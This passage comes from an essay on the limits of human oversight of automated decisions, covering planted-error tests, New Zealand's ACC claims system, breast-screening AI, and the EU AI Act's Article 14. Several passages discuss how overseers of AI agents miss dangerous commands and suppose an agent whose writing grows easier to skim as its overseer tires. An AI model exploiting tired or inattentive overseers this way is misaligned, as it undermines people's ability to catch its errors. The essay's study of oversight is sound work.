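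Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) repeated this with 125 newly trained American airport screeners in *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners*. The screeners first checked three blocks of bags in which at most 5 percent held a threat, then one block in which half did, with feedback. In a final block with few threats, they found more of the threats than in the first three. Everyone did the blocks in the same order, so practice may explain part of the gain, and the study didn't measure whether it lasted until the next day.

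Planted images don't make airport security reliable. In 2015 undercover testers got mock weapons or explosives past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News. Those tests included searches of people as well as bags, so they don't measure how well screeners read images.

A less strict criterion produces more false alarms. At an airport, a false alarm leads to a bag search, but in an office it may deprive someone of a payment they were entitled to, unless a colleague checks the reversal before it takes effect.

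Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because the operator would stop trusting it. This is a real risk if the overseer can't tell planted failures from the machine's own. If the benefits software makes 5 mistakes per 1,000 claims and the office adds 45 fake ones, an overseer who took them all for real mistakes would think the software's error rate was almost ten times what it is. The airport method avoids this by revealing each planted item straight away. But an X-ray machine that only displays a bag makes no decision for the screener to distrust, so the airport evidence can't settle whether Bainbridge was right about automated decisions.

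The 2019 group finds catch trials promising but points out that they work by secretly making a dependable system less reliable. Feedback may matter more than the added failures. Frequent failures didn't keep busy people alert in the 1993 gauge experiment, but unlike the airport screeners, those people never learned what they had missed. Whoever plants an error knows the right answer and can tell the overseer immediately, which is rarely possible with a real error.

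Planted errors can also measure the catch rate. If an overseer catches 30 out of 50, the estimated rate is 60 percent, give or take about 14 points. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in the output of AI agents and responding to misses with a break, a change of task or retraining. They caution that keeping records of these results is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well on the measure instead of overseeing well. The planted errors have to resemble real ones and must never take effect. Anthropic planted one dangerous command for each tester, so its experiment measured vigilance but did not test whether repeated planting would improve it.

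### Giving the machine only part of the decision

The 2019 group prefers to give people less to oversee. The designer splits a decision into parts, gives the machine only those it does better than a skilled person, and leaves the rest to people. At an airport border, for instance, a gate can check passports while officers and sniffer dogs search for drugs. Nobody watches the gate, so the officers have absorbing work and keep their skills. When people and machines are about equally good at a part, the part can pass back and forth between them.

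The arrangement works only if the machine does its part almost without error. Otherwise, someone still has to monitor it while other work competes for their attention, and people in the gauge experiments missed most failures under that condition.

The group's example is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), a public body that pays for treatment and lost earnings after accidents, no matter who was at fault. It receives about two million claims a year and accepts 96 percent. Staff used to process them all by hand. A system described by ACC (2018) took over the simple ones that September:

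1. A doctor or other provider sends in the claim. Fixed rules pick out special types, such as hearing loss, and send them to specialist staff.
2. A statistical model estimates the probability that a person would accept the claim. The diagnosis counts for more than everything else combined, including the delay in claiming and certain warning words in the description of the accident.
3. If the probability is above a threshold that ACC has set, the system accepts the claim.
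4. If it is just below, a second model estimates how complex the claim is. The system accepts simple ones, because they cost too little to justify a closer look.
5. Everything else goes to a member of staff, and only staff can decline a claim.

The models use logistic regression, a much simpler method than deep learning. The system looks up a number for each feature of the claim in a table, adds the numbers, and converts the total s into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A total of 0 gives 50 percent, and 4 gives about 98 percent. ACC chose this method partly because staff can see what raised or lowered a score. Very rare diagnoses get a large negative number, so a person always decides those claims.

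ACC's *How we assess claims* gives two examples. A man who sprains his ankle walking the dog has his claim approved immediately. A woman who falls off a cliff has to wait for a person to review hers, because her injuries include a hernia, which accidents seldom cause. The system can be wrong about either claim, but it can't refuse one, so the only wrong decisions it can make on its own are payments to people who didn't qualify. ACC can revisit those later.

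### How the New Zealand system has fared

The system accepted 60 percent of 33,000 claims in its first week, according to RNZ (2018), New Zealand's public broadcaster. ACC had set the threshold to accept 70 percent of ordinary claims, but this left so many for staff that they struggled to keep up. Because the automatic decisions looked accurate, ACC lowered the threshold until the system accepted 90 percent. A review from October 2019, released with ACC's *Your Official Information Act request* (2022), found that the system had taken 1.18 million claims from submission to acceptance in a year. ACC's *How we use algorithms to improve customer experience* later reported that 92 percent of general claims were accepted automatically.

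Staff rechecked about 650 automatic acceptances a week. In the first 37,000, they found 7 that ACC should have declined, or about 1 in 5,300. That is an excellent result, but staff came across a mistake only about once every eight weeks, and people are bad at spotting mistakes that rare. Even if they noticed only one in ten, the true rate would still be about 1 in 530. ACC could find out how many they miss by planting some invalid claims.

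The system approved 65 percent of claims within an hour, compared with under 20 percent before. But the average time to approve a simple claim fell only from 14 hours to about 12.5. If both figures cover the same claims, the other 35 percent must have waited about 34 hours on average.

Less is known about the claims left to people. ACC eventually declined 2,227 of the claims lodged in 2018 because the time allowed for a decision had expired, and 9,136 of those lodged in 2025. The number had already more than quadrupled between 2016 and 2018, so the new system probably didn't start the rise. Finity's *External Review of Accident Compensation Corporation* (2025) concluded that ACC had become worse at helping injured people recover, and blamed a loss of focus on managing claims, inconsistent processes and weak incentives. These figures don't show whether staff judge difficult claims better now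 that they no longer see the easy ones, which was the intended benefit of dividing the work.

Since June 2026, ACC has also used a language model to search the files of people on weekly compensation for sprains and similar injuries, looking for payments that staff might suspend. A mistake here can cost people their income. In *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider*, Bradley (2026) reports that the first trial version wrongly flagged roughly 80 percent of claims. ACC settled on a version that flagged about half. Clinical advisers recommended suspension in 23.5 percent of cases reviewed with the tool, compared with about 15 percent when staff chose which cases to review.

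A person still makes every decision, as ACC stressed in its reply to critics, but that person now receives a case because software has flagged it as doubtful. ACC's own analysis listed over-reliance among the risks. During the trial, staff who referred a claim to an adviser had to explain why they thought the person's incapacity was unrelated to the injury, which invites them to look for reasons to agree with the flag. The rise from 15 to 23.5 percent could mean that the tool finds better cases, or that its flags sway reviewers. ACC could tell these effects apart by mixing in unflagged claims without telling reviewers which were which.

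ACC's suspension letters have nearly quadrupled since 2021, according to Walton (2026), in *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions*. The trial of the AI assessment tool began only in October 2025, so the tool can't have caused the earlier part of that rise. ACC denies using it to cut costs, but hasn't published what happened to the roughly 2,100 claims the tool has flagged.

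The MASAI trial in Swedish breast screening offers stronger evidence for dividing work with a deep-learning system. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. Hernström and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that arrangement or to one in which an AI system first scored each image. The highest-risk images then went to two radiologists and the rest to one, who could also see the system's marks. With the AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 percent fewer readings. The system decided nothing by itself, so the trial supports using a machine to direct people's effort. It can't separate the effect of the sorting from that of the marks.

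### Whether an AI agent's work can be divided

ACC could divide its decision because staff had already made that decision 12 million times. It knew which claims were easy, could measure the error rate on those alone, and could let the system make only the less serious kind of mistake. A general-purpose agent, by contrast, may repair a database in the morning and book a flight in the afternoon. Nobody has an error rate for each of its possible tasks or can tell, without one, which tasks it does better than a skilled person.

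A company can instead divide an agent's work according to its consequences. Mitchell and colleagues recommend stating in advance what an agent may do without approval, to save people's attention for decisions that need judgement. Dividing work this way limits the harm from a mistake, even if nobody knows how often mistakes occur. But permitted steps can together cause harm, as in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

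An agent with one narrow, repeated job is much more like ACC's system. The benefits office could let its software approve clear claims and send every claim it might refuse to a caseworker, so the decorator's claim would reach someone who knows the expenses rule. If 300 of the 1,000 daily claims needed half an hour each, the office would need 19 caseworkers instead of one overseer.

### The remedies ranked

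The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they help people and machines together catch more of what they should. A remedy low on the list may still work well.

| Remedy | Limit it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine sorts cases, people judge them | Capacity | Large randomised trial in breast screening | Misses may rise where people look less |
| Breaks and rotation | Attention | Many laboratory experiments and an airport study | Staff time |
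| Planted errors with feedback | Attention, attitude | Laboratory experiments and a test with 125 screeners | False alarms |
| Returning work at intervals | Attention, skill | One controlled experiment on monitoring, none on skill | Slower work |
| Deciding first | Attitude, skill | Several trials, none on skill; people also reject more good advice | Doing the work twice |
| Accountability | Attitude | Helped students, no clear effect on pilots | Managers' time, defensive objections |
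| Warnings and practice with failures | Attitude, knowledge | Small experiments with partial benefits | Training time |
| Machine decides clear cases alone | All four, by leaving less to oversee | ACC's audit, with no comparison group | Staff for the remaining cases |
| Second overseer sharing the watch | Attention | No benefit in simulated flights | A second salary |

None of these tests involved people supervising AI agents. For agents, researchers have tested clearer prompts and automated checks, which worked better than letting users set rules in advance. Most of Mitchell and colleagues' recommendations for agents are still proposals. They suggest grouping related actions so that a person can review them together, and asking "what evidence would change your mind?" before a risky approval. They also suggest that no one who gains from the agent's work being approved should be the one to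 approve it.

Two of the proposed remedies would detect failing oversight before it leads to an accident. A company could watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or for an agent whose writing becomes more confident and easier to skim as its overseer tires. Both would be easy to try, since companies that run agents already log most of the data. But a faster reviewer may have become better at the job, so the company would also need to plant some errors and check whether the reviewer catches them.

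## Laws that require human oversight and what they assume

These remedies are optional, but a growing number of employers must keep a human overseer. Human review is becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). The European Union's AI Act goes further and lists what the overseer must be able to do.

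### What Article 14 asks for

The Act's oversight rules cover AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Some are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others do sensitive work in fields that, according to The National Law Review, include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act also covers software that helps public authorities decide who gets benefits, so the benefits office would have to follow these rules if it were in the EU.

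The European Commission's *Article 14* currently requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must also enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things, each of which is constrained by human limits.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What gets in the way |
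|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | Engineers can't read a neural network's rules, and people miss rare faults |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Students warned about automation bias still missed events that the computer failed to announce |
| Interpret its output correctly | Explanations often lead people to accept wrong answers as well as right ones |
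| Decide not to use it, or override its output | Even very experienced radiologists followed wrong advice about half the time |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Knight Capital's staff saw the problem but took about 45 minutes to end it |

A provider can build in the power to override or stop a system, and an inspector can test whether it works. Checking whether an overseer understands the system or remains aware of automation bias is much harder. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or require anyone to measure that share. It also doesn't mention fatigue, shift length or practice at doing the work by hand. An office could show its overseers a slide about automation bias and argue that it had enabled them to remain aware of it.

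A court might disagree, because the article requires oversight to be effective. But *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that the article doesn't define "effective". European standards bodies are supposed to work out the details. A company that follows their standards will be presumed to comply, but courts will still have to decide whether its oversight was effective.

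Article 14 has a more specific rule for systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border control. Separate confirmation is important because two-person crews in simulated flights made as many errors as people flying alone.

### When the duties apply

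Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and lawmakers agreed to one in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) applies the duties from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed fields, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready in time.

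If a system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, they will cover it only once its design changes significantly. A bank that starts using a credit-scoring system in 2026 and never changes its design much may never have to comply. Systems meant for public authorities, like the benefits software, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The amendments did not change Article 14's wording, but they weakened a related duty that already applies. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to take measures to support that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A separate duty to give overseers the necessary competence, training and authority remains, but lawmakers have postponed it along with Article 14.

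### Green's case against these laws

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some, such as the EU's data protection law, limit decisions that a machine alone makes. Others, such as a Canadian directive, stress that officials must keep their discretion.

Green argues that people can't provide the oversight such policies require. Because lawmakers assume they can, the policies also make flawed algorithms look safe enough for governments to use. An agency can answer complaints about its software by pointing to the official who signs off on each decision, even if that official catches hardly any mistakes. Green thinks this gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies and software companies avoid responsibility for the harm the software causes.

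Green's argument that oversight lends legitimacy to bad software is only as strong as the evidence that overseers fail. If an agency's overseers catch most mistakes, the agency is right to reassure people. The argument is weaker for the screeners in Allegheny County, who often recognised when a risk score was too low, than for a caseworker with 29 seconds per claim.

Green wants institutions to decide whether an algorithm should be used at all, instead of relying on individual overseers. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

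Walter (2023) also argued that the draft AI Act shouldallow human overseers only where they have been shown to prevent harm in the case at hand. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* called for compulsory tests. Article 14 requires neither this evidence nor the tests. The benefits office could test its overseers cheaply with planted errors, but it would have to repeat the test, because overseers who do well before the software arrives may lose skill or grow complacent afterwards.

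Sterz and colleagues reply that Green's evidence is no reason to give up on human oversight, because the research is mixed and some designs help. In one design, the machine produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95 percent. A person then chooses from the set, unless it has only one answer, which becomes the decision. On certain tasks, people who had to choose from the set were more accurate than people who could choose any answer. This design works partly by limiting the person's freedom to disagree, so it does not fit easily with Article 14, which protects the power to override any output.

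Another reply is that overseers do more than catch errors. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, connects human oversight with fairness partly through accountability and empathy. A claimant may reasonably want a person to listen to their case, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the software. A caseworker who hears appeals would meet this need much better than an overseer who approves 1,000 decisions a day and never talks to claimants.

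### Whether overseers prevent discrimination

One purpose of Article 14 is to protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human decision-makers provide that protection. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes how the researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

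The researchers used these results to train two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" models left out both. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 477 saw a generic model's advice, 474 saw a fair model's advice and 460 had no AI. The professionals earned more if the person they hired solved more sums, or if the person they lent to repaid more.

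The researchers told people with a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these people followed its advice as often as others followed the fair model's. Professionals without AI tended to favour women, those with a fair model showed no gender preference, and those with a generic model discriminated against women. The generic models also led people to discriminate against Italians. The fair models did not remove bias over nationality, and people's own preferences influenced their choices as much with either kind of model as without AI.

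The professionals didn't follow the advice closely. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, so *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes their behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. But a slight lean toward biased advice, repeated over many decisions, is enough to disadvantage a group. The professionals' decisions showed some of the generic model's bias and almost none of its accuracy.

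| Task and model | Average result without AI | With the model's advice | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, generic | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring, generic | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The lending figures count points repaid, and the hiring figures count sums solved. Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance. The last column may overstate the models' performance, because the researchers didn't test them on a separate group of applicants.

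The experiment is weaker evidence about appointed overseers. The professionals' job was to pick good performers, and their pay gave them no reason to prevent discrimination. In follow-up interviews, participants said that in their real jobs they also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An overseer whose only task was to look for discrimination might do better. But many companies will probably give the oversight role to the managers who use the software to hire or lend, and the results apply directly to those managers.

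Removing gender and nationality from the model did more to reduce gender bias than warning people about it. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the decisions that people and AI make together, giving overseers feedback on their biases, and telling them when to override the software.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

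Sterz and colleagues try to supply the definition of effectiveness that Article 14 lacks. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer needs four things to achieve it:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
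- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

Epistemic access covers most of what this account calls capacity, since an overseer without enough time or knowledge can't tell which decisions are wrong. It also covers skill that has faded. Self-control corresponds to attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles in a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.

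Attitude is harder to classify because the problem can lie in what overseers know or in what they intend. An overseer who wrongly believes that the software never fails may sincerely want to protect claimants, so the problem is one of knowledge. One who knows the error rate and doesn't care has unfitting intentions. So does an overseer who overrides the software in order to discriminate, a danger that capacity, attention and attitude don't cover.

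Causal power doesn't correspond to any of those three limits either. If the benefits overseer recognises the mistake in the decorator's claim but the payment system doesn't apply the correction, the decorator still gets no money. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that have no effect, such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work. Article 14 covers causal power better than it covers the other conditions, and it barely covers intentions.

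Sterz and colleagues' conditions are more useful for explaining why oversight failed than for predicting whether it will work. They deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because that depends on the job, so almost any missed error can count as proof that the overseer didn't know enough. An office would still have to measure what share of errors its overseers catch to know whether they meet the standard.

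### Reviewing the whole system

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they don't expect one person to achieve this by checking individual decisions. They add compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts, as a third layer alongside real-time and systemic oversight. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might respond to patients' reports by ordering that a diagnostic system be retrained.

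Because systemic oversight covers many decisions, it can reveal a bias that nobody could see in a single case. Suppose the benefits software approves 60 percent of men's claims and 50 percent of women's, although the claims are equally good. It refuses 50 of every 100 women, ten more than it would at the men's rate. An overseer who reads one woman's refusal cannot tell whether she is one of those ten. But if 500 men and 500 women apply in a day, the software approves about 300 men and 250 women. A gap that large would appear by chance less than once in 500 days.

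An analyst can take a week to compare these totals, so the 29-second limit no longer applies. The analyst also has a definite question to answer, instead of waiting for something to go wrong, and the analyst's trust in the software doesn't change the totals. However, the review comes too late for people the software has already refused, unless the office reopens their claims. It can also miss a rare but severe mistake that hardly affects the totals. A system that can kill someone within seconds still needs protection that works in real time.

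Besides human oversight, the AI Act requires providers to examine their training data for bias and to monitor high-risk systems after they go on sale. These duties answer part of Green's criticism, provided that regulators enforce them and companies don't treat the overseer's approval as a substitute.

### Who gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame despite having had little control over it. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, blaming the operator protects the system and the organisations behind it. The Tempe case fits this pattern in part, since a court convicted the person behind the wheel while prosecutors found Uber not criminally liable.

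Sterz and colleagues set out conditions that help to identify when such blame is unfair. In their view, a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they had the power to prevent it, knew enough and had control over their own actions. An overseer with 29 seconds to check a year of bank statements didn't know enough to be morally responsible, even if the job description assigned them the check. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility may follow different rules.

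There are also good reasons to hold overseers responsible. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that people must be able to trace what an AI system does back to a human. If everyone gives up control, nobody can say who should answer for a failure, and the public loses trust. Overseers who can show that they took reasonable care at the critical stages would have a defence. Responsibility can also make people check more carefully, as it did for students in simulated flights. Some overseers could have prevented or reduced the harm, as an attentive driver probably could have in Tempe.

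However, blame can make oversight worse if it falls more heavily on people who disagree with the machine. Sterz and colleagues note that overseers who must file a report each time they override a system may let a doubtful output stand because they can't explain their doubts well enough. An employer could reduce this pressure by also asking overseers to explain a sample of their approvals.

To judge an overseer fairly, an employer or a court would need to know how often other competent people miss the same kind of error. In Anthropic's experiment, 86 percent of the testers approved a dangerous command. If a programmer in a similar job approved such a command and lost a customer's data, punishing that programmer would do little to prevent the next loss, because most replacements would approve it too. The employer would bear much of the responsibility, because it could have changed the job and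 could have discovered the problem by planting errors. The case against the programmer would be much stronger if 95 percent of colleagues had refused the command.
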